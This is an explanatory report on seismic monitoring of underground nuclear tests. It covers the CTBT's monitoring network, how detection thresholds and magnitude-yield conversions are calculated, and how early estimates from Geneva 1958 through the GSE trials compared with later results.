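# Seismic Monitoring of Nuclear Tests: Detection Estimates Made in Advance, How They Fared, and What They Imply for AI Verification

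## How seismic stations detect an underground test, and what a detection threshold is

Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests means recording ground motion to find underground nuclear explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes and mine blasts. Governments have worked on it since the 1950s. Its main international use today is verifying the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, anywhere. Well before North Korea's first test in 2006, seismologists published estimates of how small a test the treaty's network would detect, so the estimates can now be compared with results. The comparison also matters to people who hope to verify agreements on artificial intelligence using methods that no real violator has yet tried to defeat.

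### The treaty and its network

The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 states named in its text have all ratified it, and nine have not. Egypt, Iran, Israel, China and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia remains a signatory but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Support among other states is nearly universal. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, which is formally still a preparatory commission. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*, reported that the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting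 tests, which both deny.

The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once the treaty enters into force. Until then, the evidence has to come from a distance.

Most of the public evidence comes from the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 60 infrasound stations that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A CTBTO conference document (2025) counts 301 stations installed by the end of June 2025, 292 of them certified. Primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. Auxiliary stations also record continuously, but send data only when the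 International Data Centre, the CTBTO's processing centre, requests it.

Underground tests are the hardest to detect, and the IMS relies mostly on its seismic stations to detect them. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO: Goals, Networks, Data Analysis and Data Availability*, point out that infrasound, hydroacoustic signals or fallout would reveal an explosion in the air or the sea, and that every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground. The United States also runs its own classified system, and research institutes run thousands of seismometers to study earthquakes. These networks can concentrate on particular countries, whereas the IMS has to cover the whole world roughly equally.

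### The waves

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions. This sends out P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel and move at about 60% of the speed of P waves. Both are called body waves because they pass through the body of the Earth. Surface waves are slower and travel along the top. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves and comparatively weak P waves.

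P waves travel faster than S waves, so the time between their arrivals indicates the distance to the source. *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug, 2007) lists standard travel times of 62 seconds for the P wave and 108 seconds for the S wave from North Korea's test site to a South Korean station 437 km away.

Seismologists call waves regional when the station lies within about 1,600 km of the source and teleseismic beyond that. Teleseismic P waves travel through the deep Earth and lose little strength between roughly 2,000 and 9,000 km, so one country can monitor another without placing instruments on its soil, as the United States did for most of the Cold War. Regional waves stay in the crust and the uppermost mantle. They are usually larger and richer in high frequencies, but the local geology distorts them, so analysts need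 records of earlier events from the same region to interpret them.

Regional waves make it much easier to detect explosions below one kiloton (kt), the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) cites Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, as an example. Western seismologists had documented most of its 340 underground tests from teleseismic signals. When Central Asian archives of regional recordings opened after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 more explosions there, most of them below a kiloton.

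### From a wiggle to an accusation

Monitoring involves five steps: detecting signals at individual stations, associating the signals that came from the same event, locating the event, identifying what it was, and attributing it to a state if it was a nuclear explosion.

To detect a test, a station must distinguish its signal from background noise. Wind, ocean waves, traffic and industry keep the ground moving all the time, so operators prefer remote sites on hard rock. Software in Vienna filters each record into frequency bands and compares two running averages of the signal, one over about a second and one over about a minute. When the short average exceeds the long one by a set factor, often between 3.5 and 6, the software records a detection.

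About 30 of the 50 primary stations use arrays, groups of sensors spread over several square kilometres or more, to improve their chances of detecting a test. A wave from a given direction reaches the sensors in a predictable order. The software shifts each record by the expected delay and adds the records together, which strengthens the wave while unrelated noise partly cancels. If the noise at nine sensors is unrelated, this triples the signal-to-noise ratio. The delays also show where the wave came from. However, Kværna and colleagues found that one Japanese array gave no improvement at the high frequencies that best showed North Korea's 2006 explosion, because the wave differed too much from sensor to sensor, so they used a single sensor instead.

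Association, the matching of detections to events, is in some ways harder because tens of thousands of detections arrive each day, each event produces several waves at each station, and waves from different events overlap. At the prototype data centre that preceded the one in Vienna, 40% or more of a day's detections matched no event, mostly because the source was too small for three stations to record it. According to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, software now produces event lists one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts then review every entry, remove false events, split or merge others and add those the software missed. Their review cuts the number of events roughly in half.

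Software locates an event by searching for the point and time that best fit all the arrival times, and reports an ellipse that contains the source at 90% confidence. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, so seismologists aim for an ellipse no larger than that. Nobody can drill a test shaft much deeper than 10 km, so an event reliably located deeper than that is not an explosion.

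That rule already disposes of many earthquakes. For the rest, identification depends mainly on comparing wave types:

- At regional distances, analysts compare high-frequency P and S waves. Explosions produce relatively large P waves.
- At teleseismic distances, they compare body waves with surface waves. A shallow earthquake makes surface waves six to eight times larger than those of an explosion with equally strong body waves. Below about magnitude 4 the surface waves usually vanish into the noise and the comparison fails.

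Mine blasts are harder to distinguish from nuclear tests because they are also explosions. Mining companies nearly always fire many small charges in rapid sequence, and high-frequency records can show the pattern. A single large chemical charge, fired deep enough that the blast stays underground, looks the same on a seismogram as a small nuclear one. Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from other evidence, usually escaped radioactive gas or particles.

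Small events can take a long time to identify. On the last day of 1992, an event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near Russia's test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Specialists needed several months to establish that it was an earthquake.

The data centre screens out events that look clearly natural and passes on the rest. The treaty leaves identification and attribution to the member states, so governments can still disagree about what happened even when the seismic network works perfectly.

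### How to compute a detection threshold

Seismologists express the size of an event as a body-wave magnitude, mb. They measure the amplitude of the P wave at each station, correct it for distance and depth, and average over stations. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit is a tenfold change in amplitude and 0.3 units is a doubling. Agencies measure mb in slightly different ways, so two of them can give the same event different magnitudes. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the data centre in Vienna and the US Geological Survey agree closely on explosions but differ by about 0.45 units on earthquakes.

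A network's detection threshold for a given place is the smallest magnitude at which an event there has a 90% chance of being detected by three or more stations. Analysts need roughly three stations to work out a location with a meaningful margin of error. The threshold depends on how noisy each station is, how much of the signal the Earth absorbs on the way, and how the stations combine.

Merchant, Young and Chael (2015), in *NetMOD Version 2.0 Mathematical Framework*, set out the calculation behind one widely used type of simulation, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. For an imagined event at a given point, the expected signal at a station is a sum of logarithms:

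log(signal) = source strength + loss along the path + response of the site and array + station correction

The loss along the path is a negative number taken from measured curves of amplitude against distance. For regional waves, the program averages the curves for the types of crust the path crosses, weighted by the length of each stretch. It then compares the signal with the station's usual noise. The signal and the noise both vary from day to day and from event to event, so the comparison gives a probability of detection rather than a yes or no.

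A station's threshold can also be estimated from its record, without modelling the path. *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (Kværna and colleagues, 2009) did this using ten years of events from the data centre's bulletins. Suppose a magnitude 4.5 event produces a signal ten times the noise at a station. A tenfold difference in signal corresponds to one unit of magnitude, so a magnitude 3.5 event would only have equalled the noise. Detection needs a signal about three times the noise, which adds about 0.5, so the station's threshold at that moment was about 4.0.

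Averaging over detected events makes a station look more sensitive than it is, because small events show up in its record only when the station was unusually quiet or the path unusually favourable. For an array in northern Norway and earthquakes in one part of China, the simple average gave a threshold of 3.55. When Kværna and colleagues also counted the events that the array had missed, the threshold rose to 3.67. The difference is small here, but the same bias will affect any detector whose operators judge it only by the events it detected.

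The last step combines the stations. Let t be the magnitude at which a station has an even chance of detecting an event, and let σ be the scatter around it, for which Kværna and colleagues used 0.35. The chance that the station detects an event of magnitude m is then

p = Φ((m − t) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the usual bell curve added up from the left. The network's chance is the probability that at least three stations succeed. The threshold is the m at which this reaches 90%.

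A simplified case shows how much the number of stations matters. In it, all stations have the same t and detect a test independently of one another. With only three stations, all must detect the test, so each needs a 96.5% chance, and the network's threshold is about 0.64 units above t. With ten stations, each needs only a 45% chance, and the threshold falls to just below t. The seven extra stations lower the threshold by almost 0.7 units without any improvement in the instruments.

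The same ten stations would still detect almost nine in ten events just below their 90% threshold. A tester who wanted a 90% chance of escaping detection would have to stay about 0.4 magnitude units below the threshold, where the signal is about 2.4 times weaker. Published thresholds are cautious figures for the side doing the monitoring, but people often misread them as the size below which tests are undetectable.

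To draw a map, the program repeats these steps for a grid of points and interpolates between them. The maps apply to normal conditions and don't account for station failures or for the minutes or hours after a large earthquake, when its lingering vibrations raise the noise everywhere. Maps for the IMS normally include only the primary stations, because the auxiliary ones send data only after the primary network has found an event.

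### Identification and monitoring thresholds

The identification threshold is the smallest magnitude at which analysts can tell an explosion from an earthquake or a mine blast. For teleseismic signals, it is about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold, by the National Academy of Sciences' rule of thumb. For regional signals, the two thresholds are often about equal, and the identification threshold can even be lower, because one nearby station with a clean record may be enough to compare P and S waves. Identification is harder in regions where the crust strongly absorbs S waves, such as parts of the Middle East, because a weak S wave there may come from an explosion or from an earthquake whose S wave was absorbed. The National Research Council wrote in 2012 that identification thresholds in such regions still needed better measurement.

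The monitoring threshold is the largest event that could have happened at a given place and time without showing in the records, at 90% confidence. Suppose someone alleges that a state tested at a known site at noon. Analysts work out when P and S waves from the site would have reached each station, measure how much the ground moved at those moments, and convert each amplitude to a magnitude. The threshold is the magnitude at which a real event would have had a 90% chance of producing more motion than they measured at one or more stations.

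More stations also lower the magnitude above which events can be ruled out. A station whose noise corresponds to magnitude 2.5, with a scatter of 0.3, can rule out events above about magnitude 2.9. Five such stations together can rule out events above about 2.4, which is below the noise level at any one of them.

Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug report monitoring thresholds of 2.0 to 2.5 for Novaya Zemlya from the stations in northern Europe, against a three-station detection threshold of 3.5 to 4.0 on the global map. The gap exists partly because a sensitive array on Spitsbergen is an auxiliary station and so does not count towards the map. Even so, they think the monitoring threshold better reflects what a determined analyst can do. But they warn against reading it as a detection threshold, and suggest adding about half a unit to it before comparing the two. A low monitoring threshold means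 that nothing larger happened, but the network might still have failed to detect, locate and identify an event that small.

### From magnitude to tons

Treaty debates are about yield, the energy of the explosion, and seismometers do not measure yield. The conversion uses formulas fitted to past tests of known size, with the yield Y in kilotons and logarithms to base 10. All of them assume a coupled explosion, one in close contact with the surrounding rock:

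- Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: mb = 4.05 + 0.75 log Y
- Hard rock at a fixed depth: mb = 4.4 + log Y

The Nevada constant is lower because the hot, broken crust and mantle under the western United States absorb more of the P wave. The same bomb produces a magnitude reading 0.4 units smaller in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. The National Research Council treats the two constants as the ends of the range for ordinary tests in rock that transmits the shock well. It puts North Korea and China's Lop Nor site at the Kazakh end and Iran at the Nevada end.

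The slope depends on depth. At constant depth, ten times the yield gives ten times the amplitude, so the slope is 1. But testers bury larger bombs deeper to contain them, and a deeper explosion converts less of its energy into seismic waves, which lowers the slope to 0.75.

Take a network with a detection threshold of mb 3.5. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, log Y = (3.5 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −1.27, and Y is about 0.055 kt, or 55 tons. Under the fixed-depth formula, log Y = 3.5 − 4.4 = −0.9, and Y is about 125 tons. The Nevada formula gives about 185 tons. The disagreement between the two hard-rock formulas grows as events get smaller:

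| Magnitude (mb) | Semipalatinsk | Fixed depth | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 250 tons | 400 tons | 860 tons |
| 3.5 | 55 tons | 125 tons | 185 tons |
| 3.0 | 12 tons | 40 tons | 40 tons |
| 2.5 | 3 tons | 13 tons | 9 tons |

At 1 kt, the yardstick negotiators used when they designed the network, the Semipalatinsk and fixed-depth formulas differ by only 0.05 magnitude units. At magnitude 2.5, their yield estimates differ by a factor of four or five. The Semipalatinsk formula comes from explosions mostly above a kiloton, and extending it to smaller ones assumes that a tester would bury a ten-ton device at a correspondingly shallow depth. A tester who wanted to contain the radioactivity would probably dig deeper than that. The National Research Council therefore switches to a slope of 1 below magnitude 4, even with the Nevada constant. With that slope, mb 3.5 in a region like Nevada corresponds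 to about 280 tons, five times the Semipalatinsk figure for the same signal.

The type of rock can matter more than any of this. According to the National Academy of Sciences, an explosion in soft rock may need ten or more times the yield of one in hard rock to produce the same magnitude, while one in clay or water may need a tenth or less. An mb of 3.5, which the Academy equates with roughly 100 tons in hard rock, could therefore come from a kiloton in soft rock or ten tons in clay or water. Setting off the device in a large cavity to muffle it, the evasion method known as decoupling, would widen the range further. A claim that a network can detect 100 tons therefore applies only to a particular kind of rock, a particular depth and a tester who is not trying to hide the explosion.

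## Two earlier estimates corrected by real explosions: Geneva 1958 and Semipalatinsk

Formulas that convert magnitude into yield now rest on data from hundreds of explosions, but the scientists who first designed a worldwide network to police a test ban, in the summer of 1958, had data from only one.

### A network designed around a single shot

That shot was Rainier, a 1.7 kt device that the United States fired under the Nevada Test Site on 19 September 1957. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products below the surface. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that no seismic station more than 250 miles (400 km) away had detected it. After an outcry from scientists, it changed the figure to 3,700 km, because a station in Alaska had recorded the shot. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for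 Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan record contains many other signals of about the same size in the same 24 hours. An analyst who did not already know the time of the shot would have had no reason to pick it out.

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to police a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this a delaying tactic but then agreed. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts.

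The scientists at Geneva in 1958 had only one accepted way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion should move the ground up first at every distant station, while an earthquake should move it down first at some of them. A clear downward first motion at any station would therefore show that an event was an earthquake. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations around every event, each with a signal strong enough to show the direction. Upward first motion at every station would not prove an explosion, because an earthquake could give the same result if no station lay where the ground first moved down, so inspectors would have to visit those sites.

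The five-station rule determined the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, and thought existing earthquake stations could detect the underground ones. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet side would not accept that many. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise based on 5 kt, and both sides agreed to recommend a version of it.

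The agreed system had 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, published that September, the plan put 37 posts in Asia, 24 in North America and 60 on islands, each with about 30 specialists. Herbert Scoville of the CIA set out the claimed capability in an account of the conference (Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*):

- The system would identify and locate at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt.
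- It would detect underground explosions of 1 kt but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes.
- Between 20 and 100 events a year equivalent to 5 kt or more would remain unidentified and need an inspection on the ground.

The last item gives a range because the Soviet scientists favored the low end and the Americans the high end. All three claims were extrapolated from Rainier, earthquakes and small chemical explosions. The Soviet delegation was satisfied with theory and TNT data. The Americans replied that the Rainier records were too inconsistent to support much extrapolation, but they signed the report.

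### The correction of January 1959

Eisenhower had promised to stop American tests for a year once diplomatic talks opened on 31 October 1958, and all three nuclear powers tested heavily in the weeks before. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground shots in Nevada. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts seven, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight and consider only two, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), good enough for judging the proposed network. American seismologists recorded the shots on a line of temporary stations from Nevada to Maine, so the new records were at least better than Rainier's.

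Officials reviewed the results in Washington on 30 December, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* includes the scientists' summary. The seismic signals were about 60% as large as the scientists had expected from the Rainier test. Beyond 2,000 km, the first motion was also smaller than expected relative to the rest of the signal.

The seismologists concluded that seven of the stations that had recorded Rainier best had given unusually large readings, and they lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. A drop of 0.19 means a signal about 65% as large, which fits the 60% in the memorandum. Negotiators had treated the original figure as settled, although both magnitudes were uncertain by 0.4 either way, about twice the size of the correction.

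Shortly before the talks resumed on 5 January 1959, the American delegate, James Wadsworth, asked his Soviet counterpart, Semyen Tsarapkin, for an informal meeting. He told Tsarapkin that the number of earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given yield was perhaps ten to fifteen times what the experts had thought. He also said that the level at which the system could identify 90% of events was nearer 20 kt than 5 kt, and that getting back to 5 kt would take many more control posts. A few weeks later Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. The Geneva report's estimate was 20 to 100 a year in total.

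That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, and the lower magnitudes explain little of it. They do mean that more earthquakes are as large as a given explosion, because small earthquakes are more common than large ones. But the American count of earthquakes larger than a 1 kt explosion rose only from 10,000 to 25,000 a year. Most of the rest presumably came from the first-motion test, which the Geneva report had relied on to settle nine cases in ten. The Hardtack II records showed that the first motion had to be three times as large as the noise to be readable, not twice. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told the December meeting that the new data had not much changed the chance of detecting an explosion, but had changed the chance of identifying one.

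The magnitude error came from having only one calibration shot, and a few more shots reduced it. The first-motion error arose because the experts had chosen to rely on the start of the P wave, which is small and often emerges gradually from the noise. More explosions could only show more clearly how often it was unreadable.

### Arguing over five explosions

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, arguing that the Americans had used a different seismograph from the one specified in Geneva. In November 1959 they agreed to send scientists to a second round of technical talks, where the Americans also presented the first theory of decoupling. Barth's account, based on the transcripts, shows scientists from each side interpreting the same records in their own government's favour.

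The Americans fitted the Nevada magnitudes with M = 3.65 + log Y, the formula Romney published in *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions*. The Soviet scientists recalculated some magnitudes, dropped the smaller explosions and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. At 1 kt the Soviet formula gives a magnitude 0.55 higher. The Soviet side also wanted to exclude stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion. P waves are weak in much of that range because a layer in the upper mantle bends them away from the surface, so including those stations lowers the average. The Americans insisted on using every reading, and the statistician John Tukey told the Soviet delegation that other statisticians would find their selection very peculiar.

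Later calibrations fall between the American and Soviet estimates. The Nevada formula in current use, mb = 4.05 + 0.75 log Y, gives Blanca a magnitude of about 5.0, compared with the 1959 averages of 4.8 (American) and 5.1 (Soviet). The formula gives a 1 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4, and Richards and Zavales give a modern count of about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or greater. The Soviet delegation's opening figure for earthquakes larger than a 1 kt shot, 7,400, was nearly right, but the delegation cut it to 3,000 in its final report. The Conference of Experts' estimate of 10,000, based on Rainier alone, was closer to the modern count than the Americans' 25,000.

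With so few explosions, each side's formula could fit the data once that side had chosen which points to keep. The disagreement had large consequences because the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions determined how many inspections the West would demand on Soviet soil.

### How the 1959 figures held up

Given the evidence available, the American revision was an improvement, but it was badly wrong about the prospects for monitoring. The table compares Romney's 1959 figures with the later values that Richards and Zavales give.

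| Quantity | American figure, 1959 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Magnitude down to which a global network detects events reliably | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, with fewer stations |
| Yield of a magnitude 4.75 explosion in Nevada | 19 kt | 10 kt |
| Yield of a magnitude 4.75 explosion at Semipalatinsk | 19 kt | 2.5 kt |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that look like 5 kt explosions | 100 to 500 | about zero |

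Every error in the table made monitoring look harder than it was. Some of the errors did not involve explosions. The estimate of Soviet earthquakes, for example, was extrapolated from records for just two years, 1932 and 1936. With better data from Project Vela, the seismology programme that the United States started after the 1959 dispute, analysts cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Jacobson and Stein, in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report a larger drop in the number expected to stay unidentified, from a usual estimate of 60 to 100 a year to between 10 and 15. By then the United States had spent more than two years demanding 12 to 20 inspections a year.

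The figure in the last row of the table fell to about zero because seismologists stopped relying on first motion. In the early 1960s several of them began comparing surface waves with body waves instead. By the 1980s analysts could tell earthquakes from explosions for all events above magnitude 4.5. They could identify about 90% as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and they used the surface-wave comparison to identify the rest.

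A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, set up to repair the Geneva system, partly anticipated this method in January 1959. It estimated that surface waves alone could identify at least 25% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* calls that figure conservative and says the true one might be much larger. The panel also cautioned that all the estimates were limited by the small sample of nuclear shots behind them. Its recommendations led to the funding that made the later methods possible, but the negotiators had to decide before the results arrived.

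Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958, which was never built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. The American government had said it wanted to monitor down to roughly magnitude 4, where seismic signals have ten times the amplitude. The belief that seismology could not adequately monitor underground tests helped keep them out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Inspections were another obstacle, as Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offered two or three. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

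### Nevada's formula in Kazakhstan

The two rows for magnitude 4.75 in the table come from a February 1960 US proposal to ban underground tests above that magnitude. American experts thought that magnitude corresponded to about 20 kt everywhere. The Soviet Union accepted the figure a month later, on condition that smaller tests stopped too. Neither government knew that the limit would have allowed explosions about four times larger in Nevada than in Kazakhstan.

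One hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported seismic waves as strong as a 5 kt explosion would make in the conditions of the Rainier test. Albert Latter, the American physicist behind the decoupling theory, said he did not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right.

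In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3 kt nuclear device, in salt in New Mexico. Based on chemical explosions, scientists had expected a signal about two and a half times smaller than the same shot would make in tuff, the compacted volcanic ash of the earlier Nevada tests. Instead, the signal was larger than that of Logan, an earlier 5 kt test. Standard travel times also put the shot about 130 km deep, when it was about 350 metres down, because waves moved at different speeds in that region. Under a rule that treats deep events as natural, analysts would have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

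The error became a treaty dispute after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kt from 31 March 1976. The United States had to judge Soviet compliance from stations outside the Soviet Union, mostly using teleseismic P waves, and its best-known calibration curve came from its Nevada site. Unless analysts corrected for the 0.4-unit magnitude difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk, their estimates of Soviet yields were too high.

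Suppose stations abroad measure mb 6.1 for a Soviet test. The Nevada formula gives

log Y = (6.1 − 4.05) / 0.75 = 2.73, so Y is about 540 kt.

The Semipalatinsk formula gives

log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, so Y is about 160 kt.

The first result would be a gross violation, while the second is within the margin of error of the limit. The two formulas have the same slope, so the Nevada one overstates a Kazakh yield by a factor of 3.4 at any size. A different pair of fitted formulas, in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 390 kt (Nevada) and 140 kt (Kazakhstan) for the same event. The two Kazakh results fall on opposite sides of the limit, so even a good calibration could not settle compliance for a single test close to 150 kt. The governments had foreseen this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended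 breaches a year would not count as violations.

American analysts knew they had to subtract something for the difference between the sites, but they disagreed about how much. An analyst who subtracted 0.2 magnitude units instead of 0.4 would have estimated a test of exactly 150 kt at about 280 kt. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150 kt limit in a number of tests.

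To correct this, analysts needed either a shot of known yield at Semipalatinsk or a wave that avoided the upper mantle. More Nevada explosions would not have helped. The United States had fired hundreds there by the 1980s, and their P waves had all started through the same hot, absorbing mantle.

Seismologists first estimated the bias by comparing P waves with surface waves, which did not require knowing any Soviet yields. For explosions with surface waves of equal size, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at Soviet sites. Calculations based on surface waves put the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 through 1982 at nearly the same size, close to 150 kt, as one would expect of a country testing up to a limit and respecting it.

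Yield could also be estimated from Lg, a strong regional wave that stays in the crust and can travel several thousand kilometres across old, stable continents. Ringdal and Fyen (1988) explain that Lg spreads more evenly in all directions than a P wave, and that irregularities in the upper mantle do not focus or scatter it. Ringdal (1989) compared Lg measurements made in Norway with yields that Soviet scientists had published for some of the Semipalatinsk tests, and concluded that Lg could give very accurate yields where the signal was strong enough. He also found that the relation between P-wave magnitude and yield differed between the north-eastern and south-western parts of the Shagan River testing area, so a single formula for all of Semipalatinsk averaged over areas with different relations.

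### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments arranged to measure each other's explosions at the test sites. Soviet scientists brought instruments to an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both explosions were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kt. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Both sides also recorded the explosions with seismometers.

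The planned yield of 100 to 150 kt made this a demanding test of the formulas. The Semipalatinsk formula predicts mb 5.95 to 6.08 for an explosion of that size. The Nevada formula would convert those magnitudes to 340 to 510 kt, far outside any plausible error in the cable measurement. P-wave estimates that allowed for the full bias agreed with the planned range. The National Academy of Sciences credits cooperation around the threshold treaty with giving both countries a shared understanding of how magnitude relates to yield at their test sites. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with rules for exchanging geological data and the yields of selected calibration tests.

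The Semipalatinsk experiment was a single shot, like Rainier, but it was far more informative because it took place at the disputed site, was close to the disputed size, and had its yield measured independently of seismology. However, it required the consent of the state under suspicion, and an explosion near 150 kt provides little information about the relation between magnitude and yield below 1 kt.

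### The tests that nobody had counted

Western stations also missed some explosions altogether, which no correction to yields could reveal. When the Central Asian archives opened, 26 such explosions came to light, out of 340 underground tests now known to have taken place at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists working from teleseismic signals had therefore failed to recognise about 8% of the tests at the most closely watched site in the Soviet Union.

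This failure was not surprising by the standards of the time. A 1 kt explosion at Semipalatinsk measures about mb 4.45, and the worldwide network of standard seismographs that the United States set up in the 1960s could routinely sort events down to about mb 4.5. Most of the 26 were below 1 kt, and the seismologists had not claimed to detect every explosion that small.

A larger test could also be missing from the public record for other reasons. The first Soviet underground explosion, on 11 October 1961, had a magnitude of about 4.8, and six stations of the American network and one in Sweden recorded it. The following February, the Atomic Energy Commission announced a different test, which the press widely reported as the first. The October explosion was not widely listed as the first until the 1980s.

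Western seismologists missed the 26 tests because they had only teleseismic waves. The stations that recorded regional waves were inside the Soviet Union, and outsiders could not see their data. Calibration played no part in the misses, and the high efficiency that made Soviet tests look too large also made them easier to detect than Nevada tests of the same yield.

Better instruments could partly make up for distance. Ringdal estimated in 1989 that NORESS, a new array in Norway about 4,000 km away, could detect a coupled explosion of 0.1 kt or less at Semipalatinsk under normal noise conditions. But NORESS was only one station and had been running for only a few years. The Soviet Union stopped testing at Semipalatinsk also in 1989.

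## The thresholds published for the treaty network before 2006

To monitor a worldwide ban, governments needed dozens of stations like NORESS and a way to combine their records. A group of scientists in Geneva had been working on both since 1976, and their trials led to the first published estimates of how small a test the treaty's network would detect.

### The Group of Scientific Experts and its trials

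Seismologists still met at the Geneva disarmament talks after 1958, but only occasionally. After a meeting in 1973, the Swedish defence researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that these meetings would never produce a working system, and they called for a standing group with a mandate from governments. Many delegations took up the idea, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). On 22 July 1976 the Geneva conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which later designed the treaty's seismic network.

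The group started from a 1969 estimate by seismologists from ten countries that 50 to 100 good stations could detect explosions of 10 kt or more anywhere and explosions of 1 to 10 kt in most regions. The seismologists expected difficulty below 1 kt.

The GSE first planned for analysts to read arrival times and amplitudes off each station's seismograms and send the numbers over the weather services' telex network. They would send the seismograms themselves only on request. The first large trial, GSETT-1 in 1984, worked this way. GSETT-2, in 1991, added the seismograms, and four experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that reconciling the four centres' results proved so complex that the experts decided one centre would be better. By then the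 Cold War was ending, and governments dropped their objections to sharing continuous data as it came in.

GSETT-3 used a single prototype data centre in Arlington. It ran at full scale from 1 January 1995 until the centre in Vienna took over in February 2000, and published bulletins listing 99,212 events in that time. By August 1996 it had drawn on 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, and 32 of the 50 primary stations planned for the treaty were taking part.

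The trial was also the first real check on the theory. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian institute behind NORESS, concluded that the trial had confirmed the theoretical 90% capabilities for areas with good station coverage, and that this gave confidence about other areas too. The conclusion about other areas was an extrapolation. The trial had more auxiliary stations than it needed in Europe, North America and Australia, because those stations were available, and few in many of the places where monitoring was harder.

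Seismologists also measured the threshold directly, by comparing the prototype's bulletin with other earthquake catalogues. Over the first 18 months, the 90% threshold was about magnitude 3.5 or lower in north-western Europe and parts of North America, Central Asia and Australia. It was about 4.0 across most of the rest of the Northern Hemisphere and reached 4.6 in some remote southern oceans. These figures use the US Geological Survey's magnitudes, which differ from the data centre's for earthquakes, so they aren't exactly comparable with later maps.

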